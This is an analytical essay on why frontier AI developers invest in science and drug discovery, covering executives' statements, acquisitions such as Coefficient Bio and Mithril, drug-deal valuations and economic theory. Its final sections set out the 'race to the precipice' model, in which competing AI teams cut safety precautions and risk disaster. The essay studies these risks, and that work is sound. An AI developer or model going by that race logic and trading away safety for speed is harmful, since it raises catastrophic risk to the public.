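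Albergotti (2026), in *Why OpenAI's drug royalties proposal won't work*, objected that clinical trials hold medicine back, rather than the search for candidate molecules, and that AI-designed candidates have so far been no more likely than others to win approval. He compared the offer to giving Stephen King a free copy of Microsoft Word in exchange for a share of his next book. Altman answered that frontier science will need so much capital that OpenAI might act as an investor. That would be a different deal, because a drug company has little reason to give up royalties for software it can buy for a few thousand dollars, but it might well give them up to an investor who helps pay for a Phase 3 trial.

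Even with willing partners, the money would arrive slowly. Suppose OpenAI took a 2% royalty on a drug that had just entered Phase 1 and that, if approved, would sell $1 billion a year for ten years, earning OpenAI $20 million a year. On industry averages, the drug has a 7.9% chance of approval, which would come after ten and a half years. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the ten royalty payments would be worth about $123 million on the day of approval. Discounting for the wait reduces that to about $45 million, and multiplying by the chance of approval gives about $3.6 million today. A hundred such deals would be worth $360 million, less than 3% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. These terms are invented, and one very successful drug would change the result, but a company now guided by "time-discounted revenue" would need much better terms to make royalties a serious business.

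### What customers hear

When Anthropic launched Claude for Life Sciences in October 2025, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, its head of biology and life sciences, told CNBC that the company wanted a "meaningful percentage" of all the world's life-science work to run on Claude, as already happened with coding. This is a goal for market share, so routine paperwork would count towards it as much as work on cures.

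In the same interview, Kauderer-Abrams said that the company was under "no illusions" about the physical limits of research, and that a three-year clinical trial would not suddenly take a month. Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, made a similar point at an event where Anthropic demonstrated Claude Science. According to MedCity News, he divided the delays in drug development into three kinds. He said AI could cut the time spent finding information almost to zero and shorten the time spent organising trials and experiments, but would not change the time that cells, animals and patients take to respond, which he put at about 60% of the total.

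If Narasimhan is right, AI that removed every other delay would cut ten years to six. That would be a great achievement that patients would notice, but it is much more modest than what the invitation to Anthropic's science event on 30 June, *The Briefing* (2026), suggested AI could bring: "the greatest era of scientific discovery in human history". The two claims don't strictly conflict, because AI could also reduce the number of failed trials by choosing better drug candidates. But drug companies know how long trials take and wouldn't buy from a company that promised miracles, so their presence probably makes AI companies more careful about what they claim.

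### What scientists and the public hear

Hassabis told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that science was why he started DeepMind and why he had spent his career in AI. DeepMind's early actions give his account some support. The company entered the CASP protein contest in 2018, when it had no scientific product to sell, and later gave the AlphaFold predictions away. But founders often tell such stories once they have succeeded, and this work also brought Google a great deal of prestige, so other motives are possible.

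In January 2026, Weil told the same magazine that OpenAI came to science so much later because its models had only recently become good enough to be useful partners for working scientists. He added that faster science might be the greatest benefit of advanced AI. His explanation for the timing is plausible, given how quickly the models had improved at mathematics, but he would have had good reason to give it even if OpenAI had been reacting to Google's Nobel Prize.

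Weil revealed more two months later in a long interview, Accelerate Science Now's *Kevin Weil (OpenAI)* (2026). He said OpenAI was hiring practising mathematicians, physicists and biologists because they could get models to do things he could not, and could teach the models to do them better. The team would probably also attempt some ambitious problems of its own, partly to learn what scientists need from the product. Weil said the mission was to see "100 scientists win 100 Nobel Prizes" with OpenAI's technology, not for OpenAI to win one. He also said that scientific software is "not a massive industry", which an executive who cared mainly about selling software to scientists would have little reason to volunteer. Weil had left the company by the time the interview appeared in April.

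The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, made the largest promise to the public. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health, including cures for diseases, and to protection against the risks of AI. It planned to begin with open health datasets and money for scientists, and set no deadline for spending the full amount. As a charity, it can pay for work that no customer would buy, but its wealth consists mostly of OpenAI shares, so it benefits when the company does well. It also had reason to appear generous at the time, because it made the commitment on the day OpenAI completed a restructuring that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had been examining for more than a year.

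### Distant cures and present costs

Critics argue that the companies use future cures to excuse risks and burdens that other people bear now. Data centres need land and electricity whether or not they help produce a drug, and the people living near one may never need the drug or be able to afford it. *AI giants lean into health care to stall public backlash* (Bettelheim, 2026) described health care as a way for AI companies to repair their image. Lloyd Price, who advises on mergers in digital health, told Bettelheim that the move would bring in new kinds of revenue but was also "a bit of a hearts-and-minds play". He added that he keeps hearing people ask which drug discovery AI was directly responsible for.

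Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained more specifically that the filing treats harms as risks to Anthropic and its shareholders, while other people bear most of them. The company does disclose the dangers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that it tells investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Chakravorti and the charity Oxfam keep a register of 103 risks from AI. One is the loss of skill among people who rely on it, such as a Polish doctor in one of his examples. According to Chakravorti, the filing mentions overreliance once and never mentions loss of skill. Both matter in science too, because biologists who stop doing their own analyses may become worse at spotting a bad one.

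Even if AI does cure diseases, that also wouldn't justify all of the data centres, because most of their computing serves other purposes. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 in about eleven days on 128 processor cores, a tiny fraction of the computing a frontier model needs. The companies can fairly answer that general models do many jobs that AlphaFold can't, such as reading the literature and planning experiments, but they would still have to show that the extra help is worth the extra cost.

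*The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026), whose signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, makes a related attack on Anthropic's promises about safety rather than medicine. It accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". Talk of cures could appeal to the same groups. According to Bettelheim, the Wall Street Journal reported in August that Anthropic was using plans for health care and biology to reassure investors before its share sale.

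Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has conceded much of this. In a post on X in the summer of 2026, he called the line that AI will cure cancer "more a cliche than it is inspiring" and wrote that most people find it deceptive. He thought the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered on their promises, and that "actually curing cancer" would win back trust. He hoped for great results in biology within years and "some early glimmers" within months. Two years earlier, in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he had warned that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they dwell on the benefits. In the same essay, he suggested that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10.

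To its credit, Amodei's reply gives the critics a test that Anthropic could fail. It doesn't settle who should bear the harms in the meantime, and the promise of a cure doesn't address electricity bills or lost skills. The S-1 does address another harm, help for people who want to build biological weapons, through safeguards in the models and trusted access, under which only vetted organisations may use the less restricted versions.

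### Five possible motives

The statements point to at least five reasons for investing in science. More than one may motivate the same company, or even the same person.

| Motive | A statement that points to it | What would help tell it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| New revenue | Kauderer-Abrams on running life-science work on Claude; Friar on licensing | The company favours profitable tasks, including dull ones, and drops science products that don't earn |
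| Proof of capability | Weil on models solving open problems | It picks famous problems with quick answers, and uses the results to sell to customers outside science |
| Recruitment | Weil on hiring practising scientists | It lets researchers choose their problems and publish, even without a product or a press release, and new staff name this as a reason for joining |
| Public and political goodwill | Amodei on winning back trust | Announcements follow bad press or come before official decisions, and concern diseases that voters worry about |
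| Sincere mission | Hassabis on why he founded DeepMind; the OpenAI Foundation's health commitment | It keeps paying for work that is unprofitable and unglamorous, and shares results that help its rivals |

Public statements can't show which motive matters most, because all five would lead a company to say much the same things. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a company sincerely wants to cure diseases. If 95% of sincere companies would announce that aim, and 90% of insincere ones would too because it is easy and popular, the announcement should raise the observer's estimate only to 51%. Now suppose the company instead spends heavily on an open dataset that its rivals can use, which 40% of sincere companies would do and 5% of insincere ones. The estimate should then rise from 50% to 89%. These percentages are made up, but the dataset is much stronger evidence because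 an insincere company has far less reason to fund one than to make an announcement.

By the same reasoning, remarks that go against the speaker's interests are more informative than promises. Weil's comment on the size of the market and Amodei's admission that the industry has not delivered are both examples. They make it a little less likely that current sales to scientists are the main reason, but they don't help much in choosing between the other four reasons.

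Companies' actions can also be ambiguous evidence of their motives. The day after filing its S-1, Anthropic announced in *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) that it had begun looking for drugs itself, including for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. Having few patients limits a drug's sales, but American law gives drugs for rare diseases seven years of protection from competitors, and some sell for more than a million dollars per patient. Treating sick children also attracts a great deal of sympathy. The choice would be better evidence of a mission if Anthropic kept the programme going after a failed trial, or made the drug cheap.

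## Deals, hires and closures: where the companies put their resources

Buying a company or closing a department costs more than giving an interview, so these decisions are better evidence of what a company wants. They are still hard to interpret, because companies often keep prices secret and a sum that would transform a biotechnology start-up may be small for a frontier developer.

### Anthropic: from software to drugs

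In April 2026 Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, a start-up about eight months old developing AI models for biology. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reportedly acquires medical AI startup Coefficient Bio for $400M+* (2026) gave the price as more than $400 million in Anthropic stock, citing a letter from an investment firm that owned half the start-up. Neither company had confirmed the deal when Fierce Biotech's *Anthropic acquires stealth AI startup Coefficient Bio in $400M deal* appeared, but the investment firm had little reason to invent a figure in a letter to its own investors.

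Coefficient had fewer than ten staff, nearly all of them former computational biologists at the drug company Genentech, and no publicly known product, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic just paid $400 million for a startup*. The $400 million price came to more than $40 million per person, which suggests that Anthropic mainly wanted the people. But it was only about 0.1% of the $380 billion at which investors had valued Anthropic in February, so the company could easily have spent that much on a project it was merely curious about.

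In July Anthropic bought Mithril Medicine for an undisclosed price. Mithril's only full-time employee was its founder, Cody Tranbarger. He used Claude to plan experiments, track contracts and draft emails, while 11 outside laboratories did the physical work, according to 字母榜's *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (2026), a Chinese account of the purchase. Mithril's two projects became Anthropic's first in-house drug programmes. Both concern rare inherited muscular dystrophies in which muscle cells lose their attachment to the surrounding tissue. The proposed treatment is an antibody with two different ends, one that binds the cell and one that binds the tissue, holding them together.

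The first results in mice are encouraging, but the experiment was small. Mice on the highest dose had about twice the grip strength of untreated mice. Four of the eight untreated mice died during the experiment, compared with one in the highest-dose group. If that group also had eight mice, chance would produce a gap in deaths at least this large about 28% of the time, so the strength measurements are better evidence. 龙玥 reports in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药* that Anthropic expects to be ready for human trials no earlier than the end of 2028. At the industry's average pace, approval would follow in mid-2039.

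Anthropic announced its plan to develop drugs for neglected diseases a few weeks before it bought Mithril. Kauderer-Abrams said these diseases might not attract traditional drug companies but "nonetheless have real burden associated with them", the Cyprus Mail reported. This is some evidence that the mission is sincere. But Atlas Venture, a venture capital firm, had already put money into Mithril, so at least one commercial investor thought the company might be profitable.

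Neglected diseases are also a tactful choice for Anthropic, which sells software to drugmakers. EMARKETER's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions* warned that Anthropic could become their competitor, and working on diseases they have left alone will alarm them less.

Developers that make drugs themselves also learn what their software does badly, a motive they mention less often than cures. AI Magazine quoted Anthropic arguing for "tight feedback loops" and for "having our own experiences alongside you all in the trenches". The company has since set up its own biology laboratory, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026). Such a laboratory could improve Claude Science even if none of the drugs worked, because its staff would notice when Claude proposed an experiment that nobody could carry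 out.

Anthropic announced the Mithril purchase on 27 October, three months after the deal and one day after its share-sale filing. Ellis-Taitt (2026), in *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers*, considered the order of the two events significant. The delay suggests that Anthropic timed the announcement with investors in mind, but it is little help in explaining why the company bought Mithril.

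Anthropic published early results from six partners on the same day. The most practical came from Enveda, a drug company whose manufacturing chemists had been spending up to 75% of their time on documents. 龙玥 reports that in a test on 1,061 pages, Claude found all 11 problems human reviewers had found and flagged seven more. Review time fell from over 25 hours to under three. A buyer would also want to know the number of false alarms, because a person has to look into each one, but many companies would pay for this work now.

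The laboratory results are harder to credit to Claude. BigHat Biosciences, which runs an automated laboratory, tested about 1,010 variants of its drug molecules in ten weeks, and the best one bound its target more than ten times as tightly as before. Claude helped reanalyse the data halfway through and change the plan. But BigHat already improved molecules this way, so measuring Claude's contribution would require a parallel run without it.

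### OpenAI: a science unit disappears

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Hybrid Event* (2025) advertised a talk by Weil on the ambition of his unit, OpenAI for Science, to "compress 25 years of scientific progress into 5". OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind on 16 April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). The next day Weil announced that he was leaving, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026), and OpenAI split up the unit. OpenAI moved Prism, the unit's tool for writing scientific papers, to the team behind Codex.

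OpenAI presented this as bringing science closer to the centre of the company, and a spokesperson told reporters that the unit's work would move directly into the groups that develop models, products and infrastructure. Quartz instead described OpenAI as shutting down side projects before a possible share sale. OpenAI had closed its video app, Sora, the month before, and TechCrunch had reported that Sora used about $1 million of computing a day. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop* reported that OpenAI was turning towards coding and business customers to regain ground from Anthropic, and planned to bundle apps such as Prism into one larger app.

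The two accounts are compatible, and OpenAI's later actions partly support both. It kept releasing tools for biologists, so it had not given up on science. But scientists no longer had their own department, with a vice-president to argue for them when computing was scarce. Work that drug companies will pay for probably survives that change better than work that mainly produces published papers. Of the possible motives, new revenue fits the reorganisation best.

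In October OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio, whose software coordinates drug programmes. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio*, reported that the terms were undisclosed and that the team and technology would join Rosalind. Orchestra had about a dozen staff when it first publicised its work in August 2025, according to 衡宇 (2026), in *OpenAI抢滩AI制药*. Its agents track tasks rather than design molecules, and work out how a delay in one task will affect the others. For instance, if a batch of a drug fails a purity test, the animal study that needed it will start late, and so will the application to begin human trials. An agent that identifies these delays on the first day can suggest booking another manufacturer.

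According to OpenAI, drug teams often manage this work across disconnected systems. Better coordination can remove waiting time between stages. Tranbarger had used Claude for a similar purpose at Mithril. So both companies paid for experience in running drug projects, which is less glamorous than discovery but useful to almost every customer in the industry.

Mills also suggested that AI companies want to be able to say they cured cancer or solved mathematics. That may explain their science work in general, but it doesn't explain this purchase well, because few people outside the industry will admire a company for spotting late shipments.

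### Alphabet: a drug company with outside investors

Alphabet has gone furthest into drugs, through Isomorphic Labs. Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in May 2026 to expand its drug-design system, according to a Reuters report cited in TMTPost's *AI大厂进军医药，但资本市场等不了十年* (2026). *All That Glitters Isn't Funded* (Eluri, 2026) reports that Isomorphic raised a record $5 billion in November and signed a research deal with Merck two days later.

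Isomorphic's two rounds total $7.1 billion. *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine to Market* (Wouters, McKee and Luyten, 2020) puts the average cost of an approved drug at about $1.3 billion, including spending on failures. By that measure, Isomorphic has raised enough for about five approved drugs, or more if its designs fail less often than other companies'. Anthropic's two in-house programmes, only one of which has reached tests in mice, are a much smaller commitment.

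Isomorphic has been slower to reach patients than it hoped. In January 2025 Hassabis expected its first clinical trials to begin by the end of that year, but they didn't, and by May 2026 the company was aiming for the end of 2026. Even if it meets that date, the trials will start up to a year late, a long delay by AI companies' standards though ordinary in drug development.

The investors who put in $5 billion presumably expect to make money from drugs. Alphabet's motives could be broader, since it has the money to wait for a return and a successful drug would also promote Google DeepMind. The partnership with Merck may be better evidence of the designs' quality than the funding was, because a large drug company can evaluate them itself. The size of Merck's upfront payment would show how much it trusts the designs.

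### A Nobel laureate changes employers

In June 2026 John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind after nearly nine years to join Anthropic. Both companies confirmed the move (Constantin, 2026, *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*). Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Gemini, had left Google for OpenAI a day earlier.

Anthropic may have hired Jumper, who led AlphaFold, to build a successor to it, to work on coding, or to do general research on its models. The hire came between Anthropic's purchases of two biology start-ups. But press reports said that Jumper had recently been working on coding tools at Google, and coding is Anthropic's strongest business.

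We can infer even less from the move about Jumper's own reasons. Researchers change jobs for money, colleagues, computing power and the freedom to choose their problems, and he may have weighed all of these. If he or others named science as their reason for joining Anthropic, that would be better evidence that it helps the company recruit. He also can't have contributed much to Claude Science, which came out less than two weeks after his announcement, before he had taken his planned break between jobs.

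Google lost Jumper, but it kept the software and the protein database. Because DeepMind published how AlphaFold 2 works, Anthropic's biologists could have learned the method without hiring anyone. Jumper brings knowledge that doesn't get into papers, such as which ideas the AlphaFold team tried and dropped.

### What the national laboratories offer

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also have agreements with the US Department of Energy, which runs 17 national laboratories. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up American research with AI. The order calls for a platform that joins the laboratories' supercomputers to the government's scientific data. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including these three companies.

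Google DeepMind promised scientists at all 17 of the Department of Energy's national laboratories early access to its research tools, beginning with Co-Scientist. Anthropic offered a team of its engineers to build agents and connectors for the department's work. OpenAI had already installed models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, and it built on that work by signing a memorandum about sharing information and exploring joint projects.

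The laboratories get early access to new tools and help from the people who make them. In return, the companies get users who have hard problems and equipment that no start-up could afford. OpenAI's December event, for example, brought together Weil and Brian Spears, who leads AI work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and helped run the computer simulations for the experiment that first achieved fusion ignition. Spears is likely to notice when a model gives him a wrong answer about fusion, and the company can learn from the mistake.

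Political goodwill is an obvious motive too. The government buys AI and may also regulate it, so a developer would be unwise to stay out of a programme that its rivals had joined. Because all three companies signed up, the agreements aren't evidence that one cares more about science than another. A memorandum of this kind also doesn't usually oblige anyone to spend money. If a company gave the laboratories a large amount of computing power that it could otherwise have sold, that would be stronger evidence that it cares about science.

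### What a drug deal is worth

Headlines about drug deals usually give the largest sum that one side might pay. In June 2025 the British company AstraZeneca agreed to pay CSPC, a Chinese drugmaker that searches for molecules with AI, up to $5.33 billion for new drug candidates. AstraZeneca paid only $110 million upfront, about 2% of the total. Up to $1.62 billion more depended on the drugs' progress through development, and up to $3.6 billion on their sales. Neither company is a frontier developer, but an AI developer that found early candidates and left the trials to a partner might sign a similar contract.

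The rough estimate of the deal's value below uses an invented split of the development payments, because the companies did not publish the size of each one. It assumes that every candidate enters Phase 1 after three years and that every approved drug meets all its sales targets five years after approval. Both assumptions are generous to CSPC. The probabilities and dates for later stages come from industry averages for each trial phase. Like the earlier estimate of OpenAI's royalties, this one multiplies each payment by its probability and discounts it at 10% a year. For example, a $250 million payment with a 52% chance of being made in 5.3 years has a value today of 250 × 0.52 / 1.1^5.3, or about $78 million.

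| Payment | Year | Maximum ($ million) | Chance | Average outcome ($ million) | Value today ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | 0 | 110 | 100% | 110 | 110 |
| Start of Phase 1 | 3 | 120 | 100% | 120 | 90 |
| Start of Phase 2 | 5.3 | 250 | 52.0% | 130 | 78 |
| Start of Phase 3 | 8.9 | 450 | 15.0% | 68 | 29 |
| Approval | 13.5 | 800 | 7.9% | 63 | 17 |
| Sales targets | 18.5 | 3,600 | 7.9% | 283 | 49 |
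| Total | | 5,330 | | about 770 | about 370 |

So the $5.33 billion deal is worth about $370 million today, or 7% of the headline figure. The real contract covers several drugs, but splitting the same payments among them makes the outcome less risky without changing its expected value. The estimate leaves out royalties, which would raise it, and the cost of finding the candidates, which would lower it.

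Narasimhan has said that better predictions of safety could raise the success rate from 8% to 16%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*. If all of that improvement came in Phase 2, the last three payments would become twice as likely, and the deal would be worth about $470 million. That is still less than 9% of the headline figure, because most of the extra money would arrive more than a decade later.

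Subscriptions bring in money much sooner. If they made up 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, as they did over the first nine months of the year, they brought in about $39 million a day. The whole AstraZeneca deal would equal less than ten days of that income. This comparison slightly understates the deal's relative value, because Anthropic pays for computing whenever a subscriber uses Claude. Even so, a frontier developer would need dozens of such deals before they mattered much to its finances.

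A developer could earn much more by owning a successful drug. Merck's cancer drug Keytruda had sales of $29.5 billion in 2024, more than twice OpenAI's revenue in 2025. Very few drugs sell that well, and the owner has to pay for the trials. But owning drugs is probably the only way for medicine to become one of a frontier developer's main businesses, and this helps explain why investors would give Isomorphic billions.

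### Who will keep the gains?

If AI makes drug discovery much cheaper, there is a good case that the profits will go to the drug companies. TMTPost cites a Wall Street Journal argument that the biggest winners may be large firms with private data, laboratories and the ability to run trials around the world. When finding candidate drugs gets cheaper, the ability to test them becomes the scarce part, and firms that have it can charge more for it.

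The drug companies also avoid depending on one supplier. Novo Nordisk has a partnership with OpenAI, and in September 2026 it also chose Claude Science (Jensen 2026, *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development*). If OpenAI asked for a share of Novo's next drug, Novo could give more of the work to Anthropic. As long as the best models are about equally good, this competition should keep the price of AI close to what it costs to provide.

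Some AI companies do get a share of the revenue from drugs they help develop. Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) described a deal between the drug company Incyte and the AI company Genesis, which is separate from the federal programme. Incyte keeps exclusive rights to any resulting products and supplies its own experimental data for training Genesis's models. Genesis can earn more than $232 million per drug programme, plus royalties. Its specialised skill in designing drugs gives it more bargaining power than the owner of a general model that anyone can rent.

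The case for the AI developers is that they won't remain just suppliers. They can hire biologists, build laboratories and buy drug candidates, as Anthropic has begun to do. One of them might also get so far ahead that drug companies had no real alternative, and it could then raise its prices or keep its best model for its own drugs. But this would take a lead that lasted years, and so far rivals have tended to catch up within months.

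The specialised AI companies look more exposed than either side. Quartz (2026) reported that shares in Recursion and Schrödinger, which both use computers to find drugs, fell by more than 5% after OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind. Investors may have feared that a general model would soon do the same work. But one day's trading is weak evidence, and those investors hadn't had time to test the model.

Under current deal terms, drug companies seem likely to keep most of the profit from any drug that reaches patients. An AI developer could change that by buying a drug company. Edward Kliphuis of the investment firm Sofinnova expects this to happen in 2027, according to Ellis-Taitt. Anthropic could afford one after its record share sale. It would gain people who know how to run trials, but other drug companies might then hesitate to trust Claude with their secrets.

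## Economic theory: why firms publish science and what races do to quality

Rivals can use many of the AI companies' scientific results for free, including the method behind AlphaFold 2. Economists have long wondered why firms pay for research and then give it away, which seems to help their competitors. Their answers, together with models of races, suggest when a company will check a result before announcing it.

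### Why firms give research away

In 1990 the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg asked why firms do basic research with their own money. He answered that most useful knowledge comes from outside any one firm, and that a firm needs its own researchers to find, judge and use it. He called basic research a "ticket of admission" to this knowledge. For example, a company with no structural biologists could download AlphaFold's predictions but would struggle to tell which were good enough for designing a drug.

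Rosenberg's argument is a better explanation of why firms do research than of why they publish it. Hicks (1995), in *Published Papers, Tacit Competencies and Corporate Management of the Public/Private Character of Knowledge*, argued that papers signal *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that is hard to write down. A company that publishes a result shows that it has this know-how while keeping most of it private. Researchers in different organisations trade such knowledge informally, and they prefer to trade with people who have something to offer. A university laboratory with unpublished data on a rare disease can work closely with only a few partners, and will probably choose a company whose papers show that its staff understand the disease.

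Letting scientists publish may also make them cheaper to hire. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, studied biologists who had received several job offers after their postdoctoral research, some from employers that let researchers pursue and publish their own work. Comparing average salaries would be misleading, because the firms that allow this may also hire the best people. Suppose a star is offered $150,000 with the right to publish or $160,000 without it, and an average scientist is offered $110,000 with it or $120,000 without it. If the star takes the job with publishing and the average scientist takes the one without, jobs with publishing seem to pay $30,000 more, even though each scientist was offered $10,000 less to take one.

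Stern avoided this problem by comparing the job offers each scientist received, and found that jobs with more scientific freedom did pay less. Frontier developers compete for a few very expensive researchers, so even a small discount on salaries could be worth having. But Stern studied biologists more than twenty years ago. AI researchers may care less about publishing, or may be rich enough to value it more than salary.

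Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi found that large firms appear to value patents but not the scientific capabilities that produce them. Such a firm might cut its research department while continuing to announce discoveries. OpenAI's decision to split up its science unit but keep its biology products looks a little like this.

### When a showcase is a credible signal

Hicks's account depends on outsiders believing the signal. In 1973, the economist Michael Spence worked out the conditions under which they should. In his example, education can show an employer that a worker is able even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to complete. More generally, a credible signal must take more effort or money for a weak sender than for a strong one, and the benefit of being believed must be large enough to make sending it worthwhile for the strong sender but not for the weak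 one.

Suppose a convincing showcase would bring an AI company $20 million in new contracts. A serious attempt at an open problem, including specialist review, costs $500,000 and succeeds one time in ten with a strong model and one time in a hundred with a weak one. A checked result then costs the strong company $5 million on average and the weak company $50 million, so only the strong company will pay for one. An unchecked claim costs either company perhaps $500,000, for a single attempt and a press release. Both can afford that, so customers learn almost nothing from the claim.

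An unchecked claim can still be credible if a false one would soon be exposed. Suppose a false claim would gain a company $20 million, but the company would lose $50 million in business if outsiders found the error. Mathematicians might have a 90% chance of finding a serious mistake in a short proof while the claim still mattered commercially. The expected loss is then $45 million, so bluffing doesn't pay. For a claim about a possible drug, the chance of exposure in the same period might be only 10%. The expected loss falls to $5 million, and bluffing pays. These figures are invented, but they show why readers should be more sceptical of unchecked claims in fields that are slow to check them. The risk of exposure doesn't deter an overconfident company that sincerely believes its claim, because it doesn't expect to be exposed.

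Even a checked showcase result is a less precise signal of a model's ability than it looks. A company that keeps its failures private can try a thousand problems and announce the one success, so a weak model with a large computing budget may produce the same headline as a strong model with a small one. Expert staff can also make up for a weak model by supplying the key idea. Records of failed attempts and human help would make it easier to judge the model, but companies seldom publish them in full.

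### Credit for being first

Scientists usually give most of the credit for a discovery to whoever publishes it first. This is called the *priority rule*, and Partha Dasgupta and Paul David analysed it in 1994. Outsiders can't easily see how hard or how well scientists work, so paying them for effort is difficult, but anyone can see who published first. A second discovery of the same fact also adds much less to public knowledge. The rule rewards scientists for sharing their findings, because they get credit only for what they publish.

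But the same rule also rewards haste, and secrecy until publication. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, cite Charles Darwin's complaint that naming each species after its first discoverer put "a premium on hasty and careless work".

The rule can have this effect even when the runner-up gets most of the credit. Kellogg Insight (2025), a publication of Northwestern University's business school, reports that in races to solve protein structures, second-place projects were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal and received 21% fewer citations. Suppose the runner-up gets 80% as much credit as the winner, and a scientist who publishes today has a 60% chance of being first. On average, she can expect 92% of the full credit. If another month of work would improve the paper by 3% but cut her chance of being first to 40%, her expected share would fall to 88%. That loss of more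 than 4% outweighs the improvement, so she should publish now. If the extra month cut her chance only to 58%, she should wait.

AI companies face a version of this rule, since newspapers are less interested in the second AI to solve a famous problem. The companies also have less to slow them down than academics do, because they can announce a result on their own websites the same day, without waiting for referees.

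### The race to the precipice

A company can also save time by cutting precautions against accidents. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this choice in a race to build the first extremely powerful AI, not a race for scientific results.

In the model, each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

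A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, while losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose two teams have *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and there are no disasters. But if one team lowers its safety level to 0.82, it wins about 66% of the time, and its chance of winning safely rises from 50% to 54%. The other team's best reply is to drop to about 0.70. The first then drops to 0.62, and so on, until both reach 0.5.

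At that point neither team can gain by changing its own choice, which game theorists call a *Nash equilibrium*. Lowering safety by a small amount *ε* would raise a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *es*. It would also add a disaster risk of *ε* in the races the team was going to win anyway, which are 1/*n* of the total. The two effects balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that number is above 1. In the example, *s* = 1/(1 × 2) = 0.5, so half of all races end in disaster, and each team's chance of winning safely is 25%, half of what it was when both were careful.

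Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Maximum capability *µ* | Enmity *e* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
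| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because each team is less likely to win and so worries less about the accidents it would cause if it won. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than recklessness. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team seldom beats four others. With *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%.

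Less hostility always makes the race safer. So does a larger *µ*, because cutting corners then makes less difference to who wins.

In the model, a race can become less safe when teams know more about capability. Teams have more reason to cut precautions if they know that they are weak or that a rival is close behind. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If it is ahead by 0.1 and *e* is 1, it takes only a tenth of the possible precautions, because if it took more, the rival would gain by overtaking it. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that real teams knew almost nothing about capability, since nobody knew how hard it would be to build a powerful AI. Companies now publish benchmark scores with every major release, and rivals can also learn something from each showcase. This information helps customers choose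 a supplier, but it could make the race less safe. The model covers only information about capability, so it gives no reason to keep the results of safety tests secret.

### Would companies behave like this?

The percentages in the table are not forecasts, because nobody can measure *µ* or *e* for real companies. Companies may have reasons for caution that the model leaves out.

One possible reason is that customers pay for safety. A commenter on the forum LessWrong made a similar point under *ai arms race*, that teams must be safe in at least some respects for their AI to be effective in the real world. If the model's two-team example included extra sales that made up for a quarter of the ground a team loses by taking precautions, the equilibrium safety level would rise from 0.5 to 0.67. If those sales made up for half, both teams would choose complete safety.

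This is a good objection for the kinds of safety that buyers notice. A drug company wants a model that keeps its data private and doesn't invent citations, and it can switch suppliers if it doesn't get one. It gains much less from a safeguard that stops a stranger from getting help with a biological weapon, and may even dislike that safeguard if it blocks legitimate work on viruses. So competition for customers could improve reliability while weakening protection against misuse.

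A serious accident would hurt every developer, for instance by bringing strict new laws, which gives them all a reason to be careful, but this may not be enough in a close and public race. The model already includes shared losses, because a disaster is worth 0 to every team, and the two-team race still ends in disaster half the time. The risk depends on how much worse an accident is than losing. Suppose a company values winning at 1, losing at 0 and an accident at −1. On the model's scale, where an accident counts as 0 and winning as 1, losing is then worth 0.5, so *e* is 0.5. The risk falls to 0% if no team knows any capabilities, even its own, but only to 42% if every team knows them all.

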